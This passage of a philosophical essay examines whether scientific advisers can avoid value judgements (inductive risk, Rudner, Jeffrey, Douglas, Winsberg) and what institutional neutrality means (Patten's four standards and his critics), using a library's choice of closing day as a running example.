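Mongin also doubts that economists take ends as given. Someone reasoning only about means would start from one end and look for the best way to reach it, but economists usually compare packages, such as one end at a low cost with another at a high cost. Milton Friedman and his followers, for example, recommended that the money supply grow at a fixed rate each year. They put little effort into how to achieve this and most into defending the rule, which meant weighing the damage from inflation against temporary gains in employment. Mongin notes that nobody objected that judging policy objectives was not an economist's job.

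This is a fair description of what those economists did, but it doesn't show that they had to do it. Friedman could have forecast inflation and unemployment under several rules and left voters to weigh one against the other. Weber's position is harder to defend if the forecasts themselves depend on value judgements.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. He was unimpressed by the usual arguments for this view, which were that having a science at all reflects a value, that scientists must choose which problems to study, and that they are human and therefore biased. Defenders of value freedom could answer that the first two choices come before the research and that bias is a failing to correct. Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers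 had separated the context of discovery from the context of justification to defend value freedom in a similar way. Values could influence how a scientist arrived at an idea, as long as only reason and evidence counted when she tested it.

Rudner's own argument is about the testing:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
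4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. He also thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they did not insist on being surer.

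Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. "Inductive risk" is Carl Hempel's term for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Statisticians deal with this risk explicitly when they choose a significance level. When there is no real effect, a researcher who tests at the 5% level will still report one about once in every twenty tests. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

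He claimed that a full justification of a scientist's decision to accept a hypothesis would have to include values, even if she did not consciously think about ethics before making it. In Ward's terms, values would justify the choice of threshold, whether or not they motivated anyone.

### How high the threshold should be

The kind of calculation that the two patients made about surgery yields a formula, though Rudner gave none. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the harm from wrongly accepting it, and b the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that a correct decision does no harm.

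If you accept the claim, it is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × a. If you reject it, it is true with probability p, so the expected cost is p × b. Accepting is better when

(1 − p) × a < p × b.

Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + b), and therefore

p > a/(a + b).

If shipping a batch of bad buckles is three times as bad as scrapping a batch of good ones, then a = 3 and b = 1, and the manufacturer should accept that the buckles are sound if the probability that they are is above 0.75. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, then a = 99 and b = 1, and the threshold is 0.99. At a probability of 0.9, the manufacturer should ship the buckles and hold back the drug, even though the evidence is equally strong for both.

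In *Inductive risk*, the philosopher Markus Dressel gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have good and bad consequences. It reduces to the same formula if a is how much better it is to reject a false claim than to accept it, and b is how much better it is to accept a true claim than to reject it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b. Accepting whatever is more likely true than not also depends on a value judgment, though it can look neutral, because a threshold of 0.5 is correct only if a = b. For the drug, this means that poisoning patients is no worse than throwing away good medicine.

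The formula shows that setting a threshold requires values, but not whose. A toxicologist could use a threshold of 0.99 because the regulator told her that false assurances are 99 times as bad as false alarms. She would then be working as Weber recommended. Rudner's conclusion that scientists themselves make the value judgement holds only if nobody else can make it for them.

### Reporting probabilities instead

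In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that Rudner's argument undermined its own conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, he reasoned, then accepting hypotheses cannot be the scientist's job.

Jeffrey imagined a scientist testing the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. The hypothesis does not determine how bad a mistake would be, because the vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose the right threshold for accepting the hypothesis is 0.99 for children and 0.75 for monkeys, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.9. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, she misleads the doctor, and if she rejects it, she misleads the vet. Using the stricter threshold in both cases would be wrong for the monkeys. If she reports 0.9, the doctor and the vet can each make the right decision.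 The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people use in countless decisions with different stakes.

Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it doesn't resemble science as we know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without stating how probable they are.

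Jeffrey can probably resist the claim that having a degree of belief means accepting a hypothesis about it. A person can be fairly confident of rain without having any view about her own confidence. Reporting a probability to someone else is harder to defend as value-free. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, points out that a scientist who gives a range instead of a single figure must decide how wide to make it. A wider range is safer but less useful, and a range from 0 to 1 is certain to be right but gives the client no information. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, makes a related argument about the form in which advisers must report their results. For instance, an adviser who can report only "low", "medium" or "high" confidence must sometimes round her opinion up or down, and either could lead to a harmful mistake.

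The adviser's choice of range involves a judgement about what would be useful, but for many clients it makes no difference. The threshold formula implies that a client should accept a claim when a/b is less than p/(1 − p). At a probability of 0.9, she should accept it if a false acceptance would be less than nine times as bad as a false rejection. If the adviser instead reports a range from 0.85 to 0.95, the limit lies between about 5.7 and 19. The belt-buckle manufacturer, with a ratio of 3, can still accept, and the drug regulator, with a ratio of 99, can still refuse. Only a client whose ratio falls between 5.7 and 19 can't tell from the range whether to accept.

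### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi defended value-free science in 1960 while still holding that scientists accept hypotheses. He argued that Rudner had confused accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. A doctor may believe that a vaccine is safe and still order another test before injecting a child. The risk to the child's life is a reason to act cautiously, but it isn't evidence about the vaccine. For Levi, a scientist as such only has to decide what to believe, and how cautious she should be depends on the standards of scientific inquiry.

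Magnus replies that belief involves a trade-off of its own. William James observed that wanting to believe truths and wanting to avoid errors are different aims. Someone who believes nothing will never be wrong but will miss every truth. Neither aim determines how much of one to give up for the other, so Magnus concludes that we must use practical values to decide. He imagines a junior scientist who publishes early because she needs a result to get tenure, and another who already has enough publications and waits because a mistake would hurt her record.

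These scientists do have practical motives, but their example doesn't show that such motives are unavoidable. A scientist could balance truth against error by asking only what would help her field. Dressel calls the weight she gives to scientific benefits T, which leaves 1 − T for everything else. An ideal scientist can set T = 1 and ignore the rest. Dressel therefore thinks inductive risk doesn't prove that scientists must use ethical values, though he argues that they sometimes should. Setting T = 1 might look like a value judgement, since it treats the consequences for other people as something one may ignore. Dressel answers, correctly, that this only restates the ideal of value freedom, but a patient who took the drug could still dispute that ideal.

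Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, offer a different defence of value-free science, against the objection that any threshold would be arbitrary without social values. They argue that anyone who thinks we can know something without being certain of it has to say how much evidence is enough, so the problem is not special to value-free science. They add that social values don't solve it. In the drug case, for example, nobody can say whether a false assurance is exactly 99 times as bad as a false alarm, or 120 times. On their view, a belief is justified if the method behind it is reliable, and value freedom is an ideal that guides how a scientific community controls error over the long run.

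This defence suits research journals, whose readers will use the findings for many purposes, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet did. If every author adjusted the threshold to the stakes she had in mind, readers could not compare results. The defence suits advice to a particular client less well. Even with a ratio as vague as "99 or 120", a regulator can see that 0.75 is much too low for the drug, which might not be clear from a general standard of reliability.

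Paul Hoyningen-Huene argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that value judgements about inductive risk do not threaten objectivity because they don't lower the thresholds that science sets. A regulator might require more evidence than a journal would, and the finding would be no less objective. But high stakes are sometimes a reason to act on less evidence. If a town's water may contain poison, officials should warn residents long before the evidence meets a journal's standard. They can do this without lowering that standard if they say the poison is suspected rather than confirmed.

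An adviser has a weaker claim to value-neutrality than Levi's scientist, because telling a regulator that a drug is safe is an action with foreseeable results. Levi's distinction between believing a claim and acting on it lets her decide what to believe without weighing those results, but she still has to choose what to tell the regulator.

### Borderline tumours

Heather Douglas argues that value judgements can enter even when advisers report only what they have seen. Magnus recounts her best-known example. In the 1970s, researchers studying the toxicity of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, prepared slides of rat livers. Over more than a decade, different teams of pathologists examined the same slides and reported different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline case as harmless will tend to underestimate the danger, which could lead to lax regulation and harm to the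 public, while one who counts them all as malignant may cause expensive, unnecessary regulation.

Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which wanting something to be true becomes a reason to accept it, from an indirect role, in which the consequences of an error affect how much evidence to demand. She allows only the indirect role when scientists are judging evidence, so a pathologist may not count a slide as harmless because the manufacturer would like it to be. She also thinks some research, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, has no foreseeable effect outside science, so the people doing it can ignore ethical values.

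A defender of value freedom can suggest that the pathologists report borderline slides separately. If they report "twenty clear tumours and eight borderline cases", the regulator can decide how to treat the eight. Magnus objects that no way of reporting to policymakers is neutral, because every report, and even a refusal to report, will have consequences. But a report can affect things people value without resting on a value judgement, as Ward's four senses of "value-laden" make clear. The separate count will affect regulation, but the pathologists can produce it without weighing public health against industry's costs. They still have to decide which slides are borderline, so reporting those slides separately makes their judgement less important but doesn't remove it.

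### Hedged and conditional findings

Gregor Betz (2013) turned this kind of suggestion into a general strategy. When the evidence doesn't establish a claim, the scientist should weaken the claim until the evidence does. She might say that warming will probably exceed two degrees, that it could, or that nobody knows. She can also make a finding conditional, as in "if emissions follow this path, and if the model represents clouds correctly, warming will exceed two degrees", which asserts only that the result follows from the assumptions. Betz's example was guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The panel told its authors to give a range if they could not support a precise probability, and an order of magnitude if they could not support a range.

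Betz's strategy doesn't require probabilities, so it avoids some of Jeffrey's difficulties. Critics reply that scientists must still decide when a hedged claim is certain enough to assert. Betz answers that some claims are beyond reasonable doubt, and that doubting them would be like doubting that the external world exists. This seems right about sufficiently cautious claims. Nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error before saying that the evidence on a new drug is incomplete.

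But cautious claims may be of little use. Magnus quotes Stephen John's warning that relying on them could lead to "policy-impotence". A minister who must decide this month whether to build a sea wall gains little from hearing that the rise in sea level could be anywhere from harmless to catastrophic. If his adviser gives a narrower estimate, she takes on some risk of error, but if she refuses, he will have to guess, probably with less knowledge than she has. Betz has shown that advisers can often avoid inductive risk, but whether they should depends partly on how much the client needs a definite answer.

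### Settling open choices by a coin

Sometimes the evidence supports two models equally well and the adviser must use one of them. Several writers have suggested that she could keep her values out of the choice by making it at random. Magnus traces the idea to Neurath, who proposed drawing lots, and also finds it in Betz, who suggested rolling a die, and in Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who suggested flipping a coin.

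Magnus rejects this suggestion because the decision to toss a coin is itself a practical one. If he tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants, a full explanation of where he ate includes his wish to have lunch without spending long deciding. The same is true of a scientist who tosses a coin to choose between models. However, the suggestion is still partly right, because her values explain why she tossed the coin but, as with the shopper's soup, not which option she ended up with. A statistician who would like the library to close on Sunday cannot tilt the result through her choice of model if she makes that choice by tossing a coin.

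Magnus has a better objection, that a coin cannot replace a threshold. Inductive risk arises whenever a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, not only when two hypotheses are tied. The scientist would have to either toss a coin for every such conclusion or decide how close the evidence must be before she tosses one. A coin toss also gives the client no information about the world. If Sunday is the quietest day in one model and Wednesday is in another, the board would learn more from seeing both results than from seeing only the one chosen by the toss.

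### Handing values over

In Weber's arrangement, the client supplies the values. Under the threshold formula, the client need only tell the adviser how bad each kind of mistake would be, but Winsberg (2024) argues in *Managing Values in Science* that nobody can do this in practice.

Winsberg imagines that you want to cross a road as a truck approaches, and you ask a friend who is an expert on trucks whether you can make it. To answer yes or no, your friend must estimate when the truck will arrive and also weigh your life against your wish to reach the other side. Telling the friend to err on the side of safety isn't enough, because if two brands of speed detector give different readings, the friend needs to know how much safety you want before choosing between them. This is why he thinks of values as weighted preferences, with weights that have to cover everything that might result from a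 decision. He also argues that people can't fully separate their values from their beliefs, even in their own case, because they directly observe only what they are inclined to do.

Winsberg's main illustration is a model of what would happen if South Africa set a minimum price for alcohol. The researchers estimated that a minimum of 10 rand per standard drink would immediately cut consumption by 4.4%, raise spending on alcohol by about 18%, and prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. They divided drinkers into five wealth groups. If they had used ten, readers might have seen whether the policy made the poorest tenth worse off to the benefit of the tenth above it. Winsberg thinks that a researcher who cared most about the very poor would probably use ten groups, while one who cared most about saving lives might use five to avoid distracting readers from the benefits. The researchers also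 had to make many other choices, including how much less to count future costs than present ones and how many drinkers to assume would switch to home brew.

When a model involves only a few choices, experts can run it each way and show the client all the results. But twenty choices with two options each produce 1,048,576 versions of the model, too many for a minister to read. Winsberg argues persuasively that a client cannot supply, and an adviser cannot disclose, every value that might bear on a complicated piece of research.

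Clients often need only a rough idea of the values involved. Winsberg grants that if you learned that a friend's values were wildly different from yours, you would know to ignore the friend's advice, and that if they were similar, you could probably trust it. A rough idea is also enough when the evidence is strong. If a claim has a probability of 0.999, a client should accept it unless a false acceptance would be at least 999 times as bad as a false rejection, and most clients can tell whether their case is anywhere near that.

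Winsberg's claim that every scientific decision involves values is also weaker than it sounds. By values he means what a theorist has to assume to make sense of a decision as rational, whether or not anyone actually holds them. A scientist who uses the 5% significance level out of habit therefore still reveals values, because she could have departed from the convention and did not. This resembles the claim that every choice reveals a preference, and it has the same limitation. It implies that a different weighing of outcomes might have called for a different method, but not that the South African researchers thought the poorest tenth unimportant. To learn that, one would have to ask them or see what they did in other models.

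Winsberg tentatively suggests that the people affected help choose the methods, contributing their values while the scientists contribute their knowledge. He admits that the scientists would first have to explain the choices and might slant the explanation.

### Words that describe and evaluate

An adviser could solve all these problems about evidence and still convey a value judgement through her choice of words. "The library is probably underused on Sundays" is not purely factual, even with the hedge, because "underused" implies that the library is used less than it should be.

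The sentence about poverty is the hardest of Mongin's three test sentences. "Poverty" is what philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates, like "courageous" or "honest". Mongin argues that the description and the evaluation in such a word are inseparable. Suppose one economist says that people with enough food, basic schooling and basic health care are not poor, and another says that they are if they can afford nothing more. The two may agree about what these people eat and earn. Mongin thinks they disagree about whether the people are poor because they disagree about whether such a life is acceptable, so they cannot settle the factual question without discussing the evaluative one.

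An adviser can report how many people have less than $5 a day, and perhaps how many have less than $3 or $10, without calling any of them poor. Mongin is probably right that this does not translate "poverty", since a reader could accept all the figures and still not know whom to call poor. The adviser doesn't need a translation if the figures are enough for the client's decision. But if a minister has promised to end poverty and wants to know whether he has succeeded, she needs a poverty line, and she has to choose it herself unless he does.

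Mongin distinguishes stating from judging, which gives the expert another option. She can report that a family is poor by the government's official definition without endorsing that definition. This works only if her audience can tell that she is quoting. Mongin imagines a central bank chairman who calls the effect of a rate rise "bad" only to persuade markets that he won't raise rates. He doesn't sincerely assert the value judgement, but outsiders may be unable to tell.

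An expert can also have an opinion on a subject and still report facts about it. In another of Mongin's examples, an economist reports that Muslims' disapproval of pork affects how much of it people eat in East London, and adds that he shares the disapproval. His remark is a value judgement, but his report on consumption is still factual. The remark may even help readers check the report for bias.

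Mongin uses these distinctions to compare four positions on economics. Robbins represents strong neutrality, the view that economists should make no value judgements in their professional work. Mongin objects that Robbins assumed all value judgements were ethical. Economists also call choices "rational", which is evaluative but not moral, and Robbins gave no good reason to exclude such judgements. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal represents strong non-neutrality, the view that values pervade all of social science, including its concepts. Mongin answers that an economist can measure income inequality in France without thinking it good or bad, and that measures such as tons of cement or numbers of supermarkets are not evaluative.

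Weak neutrality lies between these extremes, and Mongin finds it in the welfare economics of the 1930s and 1940s. Its defenders allowed economists a few value judgements, as long as they were easy to identify and to separate from the facts. One was that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off in their own judgement and nobody worse off. Mongin himself holds a position he calls weak non-neutrality. He thinks economists may and sometimes should make value judgements, that these are numerous and often hard to spot, and that some cannot be separated, even logically, from judgements of fact.

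Weak non-neutrality fits the evidence best, though it challenges Weber less than it may seem to. Mongin still holds that a core of economics is free of value judgements. An adviser can often stay within that core by replacing thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, with measurements, but sometimes the measurements won't answer her client's question.

### What the statistician can tell the board

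Suppose the statistician counts the library's visitors for eight weeks and concludes, with a probability of 0.8, that Sunday is the quietest day. She can give the board the counts, the probability and the assumptions behind it. She can add that, if the board wants to close on the quietest day, it should choose Sunday unless choosing Sunday when it isn't the quietest day would be at least four times as bad as rejecting it when it is. Board members who favor a Sunday closing and those who oppose it can both use this report without sharing her opinion of Sundays.

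She cannot decide what to count without some view of what matters. If she counts visits, a pensioner who comes daily to read the newspaper counts as much as six people who each come once a week, but if she counts individual visitors, the pensioner counts only once. She can report both figures, or ask the board to choose a measure before she starts so that nobody picks one for the result it gives. But both she and the board may overlook the deaf children who can meet only on Tuesdays.

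All this makes her report longer and less decisive. The board wanted a day, and it got two sets of counts, a probability and a question about how bad a mistake would be. That is a minor drawback when the board has a month to decide and can close on a different day next year. It would be a serious one for officials who suspect that the town's water is unsafe and have an hour to warn people, because they need somebody to say "don't drink it". An adviser who says so has weighed sickness against inconvenience on their behalf, and she can tell them afterwards what weights she used.

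## What neutrality means if every choice rests on values

The fourth step of the five-step argument is that an action resting on a value commitment is not neutral. This is trivially true if "neutral" means resting on no values. If it means favouring none of the parties to a dispute, the step seems to have a counterexample. The official who tells a town not to drink its water acts on a value judgement, but she has not taken sides between the town's Catholics and Protestants, or between the candidates for mayor.

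To conclude that institutions impose their values on people, the argument must use "neutral" in the sense that concerns favouritism, because merely having values imposes nothing on a resident. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* distinguishes three complaints about neutral government: that the idea contradicts itself, that no actual government could practise it, and that governments should promote correct values instead. It links the slogan "Nothing is neutral" to the first complaint. The fourth step would support that complaint only if no action that rests on values could leave the parties to a dispute on equal terms.

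### Neutral between whom, and in what respect

Neutrality in this sense is a relation. "The library is neutral" is incomplete, like "Leeds is nearer", until we say between whom the library is neutral, in what respect, and compared with what. Closing on Tuesdays may be neutral between Muslims, Jews and Christians, but not between hearing children and the deaf children whose group can meet only on Tuesdays. A fine of a pound a week for overdue books is neutral between rich and poor readers in the amount they pay, but not in how much they feel the loss.

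The comparison matters because the same timetable can look like a loss or a gain. Suppose the library closes on Sunday and opens on Saturday. If it used to close on Saturday instead, a Jewish reader has lost a day when she could visit. If it used to close on both days, she has lost nothing, though her Christian neighbour has gained a day that she can't use. People who agree on everything else may still disagree about which starting point is fair.

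Once these details are specified, a claim of neutrality can be true even though values explain the action. A referee committed to fair play isn't neutral between fair play and cheating, but can still be neutral between the teams, since they aren't competing over whether to play fair.

### Four standards applied to the library

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten describes policy-making as a sequence in which the state has certain intentions, adopts a policy, and can expect the policy to have certain effects. One can look for neutrality at any point in this sequence. Since an intention may be either an aim or a reason, this gives four standards of neutrality. Patten applies them to conceptions of the good, or people's views of what makes a life worth living.

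- Neutrality of aim: the state does not try to make any particular conception of the good more or less successful.
- Neutrality of justification: the state's fundamental reason for the policy involves no judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good.
- Neutrality of effects: compared with an appropriate baseline, the policy does not make some conceptions more or less successful than their rivals, or the state offsets the difference.
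- Neutrality of treatment: the state's policies are equally accommodating of rival conceptions, so that each gets equivalent help or hindrance.

How a state treats a conception of the good depends on how much the state helps or hinders it, not on how well it then succeeds, whether by winning adherents or by becoming easier to live by. In Patten's example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers can't get a game together. The authority has treated the two sports alike, although softball gains more. Conversely, if the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival at 25%, it treats them unequally even if nobody gives up either.

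To apply the standards to the library, suppose that eight Christians, one Jew and one Muslim work there, and that each opening day needs four of them. The parties are the three religions, and the baseline is a library that opens every day on a rota that ignores religion. The board might make any of these decisions:

| Decision | Aim | Justification | Effects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close on Sunday because it is the quietest day | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
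| Close on Sunday to fill the churches, because churchgoers commit fewer crimes | Not neutral | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| Close on Sunday because God forbids Sunday work, with no wish to influence residents | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| Close on Wednesday and let all staff ask for their holy day off | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |

The board that closes on the quietest day has no opinion of any religion and isn't trying to help one. But every Christian employee now has Sunday free, while the Jewish resident loses the only day she can visit the library. The treatment is unequal too, because the board accommodates one religion's holy day and not the others'. It could correct this with comparable help for members of the other two religions, such as guaranteeing staff Fridays or Saturdays off and staying open late one evening for readers who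 lose Sunday.

A board might want to fill the churches because it thinks churchgoing reduces crime. Its aim is religious but its reason is not, and crime statistics could change its mind. A board that obeys what it takes to be a divine command has a religious reason, but it may not care whether anyone else becomes more devout.

The Wednesday closing gives all employees the same right, but it has helped the religious minorities more than the Christian majority. On the old rota, everyone worked two out of every five of their holy days. Now the Jewish librarian always gets Saturday off and the Muslim librarian always gets Friday off, because nine colleagues can cover for them. On Sundays, those two fill two of the four places and the eight Christians take turns filling the other two, so each Christian works one Sunday in four.

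If a resident complains that the Sunday closing isn't neutral and the chair insists that it is, they may both be right, because the resident is talking about effects or treatment and the chair about aims or reasons. They really disagree only if they differ over which standard a library board should meet.

### A state church with a neutral reason

Patten proposed neutrality of treatment because he thought the other standards gave the wrong answer in important cases. He imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official. They don't know whether it is true, but they expect that linking the state to it will strengthen the state's authority with many citizens and make government more effective. Their aim and their reason are both neutral, yet they have given one religion an official advantage over the rest, which many people would consider clearly taking sides.

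Neutrality of effects, by contrast, is too strict a standard, since almost no policy meets it. Even basic freedoms don't, because people who are free to leave a boring way of life often do, and that way of life then fares worse than it would if the law forced them to stay.

Lister's *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights* (2015) replies that the church case shows a neutral justification is not enough to make a state neutral, but doesn't show that a neutral state can do without one. Lister also points out that every policy has unequal effects compared with some alternative, so a defender of neutral effects can answer Patten by choosing a suitable baseline. Patten's reply to critics, *Equal Recognition* (2015), treats much of this disagreement as one about labels. But he adds that anyone who calls the state church neutral will need another word for the difference between a government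 that favours some religions and one that tries not to. The losing side usually cares about that difference. Telling the Jewish reader that the board had no religious motive answers a charge of prejudice, but she still has no day when she can use the library.

### Neutrality for non-neutral reasons

Some philosophers base all other political principles on neutrality, and their critics look for a value that this supposed neutrality assumes. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they knew neither their place in society nor their own conception of the good. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that this starting point is not neutral, because it seems to presuppose that the best anyone can wish for is to follow their own path without interference.

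Patten avoids the objection by placing neutrality "downstream" of other values, as a policy that people adopt for reasons not claimed to be neutral. In his example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, which has decided to be neutral for its own reasons. The American decision rests on valuing Sweden's friendship, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Staying out may help whichever country is stronger, so the policy is neutral in aim and treatment but not necessarily in effect. The fourth step is supposed to hold for every action that rests on a value, so this example still refutes it in the sense that concerns favouritism.

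Charles Larmore thinks a neutral state needs more than this, and Gerald Gaus explains why in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*. On Larmore's reading, John Stuart Mill's principles about when the law may interfere with people are neutral between conceptions of the good life, which Gaus calls first-level neutrality. But Mill defended them by appealing to the value of individuality, which many reasonable people do not share. His principles therefore lack second-level neutrality, or what Larmore calls "a neutral justification of neutrality". For example, monks who prize obedience could live undisturbed under Mill's laws, but the official reason for leaving them alone would be an ideal they reject.

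Even Larmore's neutral justification rests on values. In *Respect for Persons* (2005), he writes that political liberalism "must itself have a moral grounding", and finds it in respect for persons. He wants a grounding that people with different views of the good life can accept, one that favours none of those views.

Gaus's work suggests another way to meet Larmore's demand. In *Against hands-on neutrality*, Bouke De Vries (2020) lists Gaus among the philosophers who let citizens accept a policy for different reasons, as long as those reasons are intelligible. A follower of Mill might then support religious freedom for the sake of individuality, a Baptist because forced worship is worthless, and a shopkeeper because persecution is bad for trade. None of these reasons is neutral, but nobody has to adopt anyone else's ideal. This approach still excludes a believer whose faith commands persecution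 and who has no other reason to accept religious freedom. It also rests on its own moral commitment that any demand on people must be one they could endorse from their own point of view.

### People who reject the underlying value

Suppose a resident believes that public institutions should honour the one true religion. The board closes on Wednesday because it thinks a public body should give every faith equal consideration. The decision may be neutral between Christians, Jews and Muslims, but not between this resident and people who believe in equal consideration, because the board has acted on their view and against his. Somebody can reject any value that supports neutrality, so a critic may conclude that no decision is neutral between everyone.

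Patten accepts that his own guiding value is not neutral. That value is fair opportunity for self-determination, a fair chance for people to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. He therefore limits the views to which the state should extend neutrality, excluding those hostile to other people's self-determination because accommodating them would deny those people their fair chance. He adds that someone with such a view who demands neutral treatment contradicts himself, because he asks the state to respect his fair opportunity while adopting policies that deny others the same opportunity.

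In another reply to critics, *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, Patten considers a racist who wants to receive public services in an all-white setting. Patten thinks the state has no reason to accommodate him, not even a weak one that equal citizenship outweighs. Non-racist services limit the man's self-determination, but he cannot complain that they deny him a *fair* opportunity for it.

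This argument works against a racist who appeals to fairness, but the resident who wants the library to honour the true religion need not appeal to fairness. He can argue without contradiction that the board should honour his religion because it is true, and make no claim based on his own opportunities. Patten can say that the resident is wrong, but not that the board is neutral between the resident's view and its own.

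Patten's limit may also exclude too much. It excludes both views that reject the value of self-determination and views that threaten other people's self-determination. The members of a religious order might think that directing one's own life is a vice, obey their abbot and leave outsiders alone. They reject the value of self-determination but do not threaten anyone else's, so Patten's reason for excluding hostile views does not apply to them. If they ask to use the library's meeting room on the same terms as the chess club, the board can agree without limiting anyone's freedom. An institution can therefore be neutral towards some people who reject the value behind its neutrality.

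The critic is right that a decision based on a value is not neutral about that value. But people in a dispute often disagree about something else. A Christian and a Jewish resident who argue over the closing day may both believe in equal consideration for all faiths, and a board does not side with either of them by acting on that belief.

### Objections to neutrality of treatment

Several critics of Patten accept that institutions can be neutral but think he has chosen the wrong standard. Chiara Cordelli imagines a state that gives theological grounds for laws that treat everyone equally. She considers these laws non-neutral, even though they meet Patten's standard, neutrality of treatment. Patten answers that the most charitable justification for such laws would appeal to equality, and that a further principle could condemn the religious motive. This partly concedes her point, because the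 further principle would be about the state's reasons rather than how it treats people.

Cordelli also imagines a state that favours one religion only in its symbols, without affecting anybody's opportunities. Patten had treated this as a kind of tax on followers of other religions, who must put up with a message of exclusion. He now adds that people also have a claim to fair access to the state's symbols. This addition is sensible, because a Muslim reader could reasonably say that the board had taken a side by putting a cross over the library door, even if the opening hours stayed the same for everyone.

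Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen prefers to ask how the state would act if circumstances were reversed. On this view, a government may give extra support to a struggling minority culture if it would do the same for the majority culture in the same position. Patten objects that a football referee who helps the losing team to make the match exciting isn't neutral, even if he would help either side. The library board faces a similar problem because it can truthfully say that it would have closed on Saturday if Saturday had been quieter, but in a mostly Christian town that may never happen.

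Lister doubts that giving people the same thing always amounts to treating them equally. If a philanthropist gives equal sums to a school in a rich neighbourhood, which can easily raise more, and to one in a poor neighbourhood, which can't, people at the poorer school may not think they have been treated equally. Patten replies that his standard concerns equal treatment of conceptions of the good, not of persons, and that it assumes a background theory of what each person should have. The reply is consistent, but it means that nobody can apply the standard fully without first settling many questions about justice.

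Another dispute concerns people who adopt a new religion after the state has fixed its days of rest. Jonathan Quong argues that if they formed their preference for worshipping on Tuesdays under fair conditions, they are responsible for any resulting burden, just as people who acquire a taste for expensive wine are responsible for its cost. Patten thinks that conditions must also be fair when people make their claim. On this view, the worshippers may ask the state to update the public timetable, but not for more than their numbers justify. A library board would likewise review its closing day as the town changes.

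De Vries objects that neutrality of treatment is unfair to people who have no interest in the matter at hand. Patten thinks a town that builds a skateboard park should do its best to provide comparable facilities for other sports. A birdwatcher who dislikes all sport must then help pay for equal treatment of skaters and swimmers, with money she could have spent on new binoculars. But the town can't afford to compensate everyone. De Vries imagines a town of 25,000 people where a $360,000 park serves 1,000 skaters, giving each $360 worth of benefit. Matching this for the 14,000 residents who play other sports would cost $5.04 million, and including 9,000 more whose main interests lie elsewhere would add $3.24 million.

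Patten can answer that neutrality is only one consideration, which a cost like this may outweigh. He can add that a town can often treat people equally for less money, for example by opening a field to every sport. Swapping shifts at the library takes very little effort. The birdwatcher's complaint is harder to answer, because one could fairly ask why sports count as rivals to one another but not to birdwatching.

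When several policies would serve the public equally well but suit different groups, De Vries would hold a lottery in which each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size. If Friday, Saturday and Sunday were equally good closing days for the library, and 10, 30 and 60 residents respectively preferred them, Sunday would have a 60% chance of being chosen. Nobody would have to pay compensation, and the Jewish residents would have some chance of getting the day that suits them. But if Sunday won, they would have the same timetable as if the board had simply chosen Sunday, and the board would have to decide how soon to hold another lottery.

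## Whether inaction or a fair procedure is neutral

An institution that wants to take no side in a dispute can stay out of it or settle it by a procedure that treats the parties alike. For example, a library board may say that it has decided nothing if it keeps its old timetable, or that the voters decided if it puts the closing day to a vote.

### Equal help and equal hindrance

In a 1975 book on universities and politics, the philosopher Alan Montefiore defined neutrality in a conflict as doing one's best to help or hinder the parties to an equal degree. He noticed that this can look like taking sides. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes Montefiore's example of two children who each ask their father for support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out or helps both equally. Montefiore admitted that the weaker child may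 find this "a very odd form of neutrality".

Joseph Raz took the example to show that neutrality and fairness are different things. The father is neutral if he stays out, but he may have no reason to be neutral. Raz thought that people are fully neutral only if they could affect the outcome and choose what they do because it will help or hinder each side equally. A father who ignores two evenly matched children because he wants to finish his newspaper has only what Raz called "by-product neutrality".

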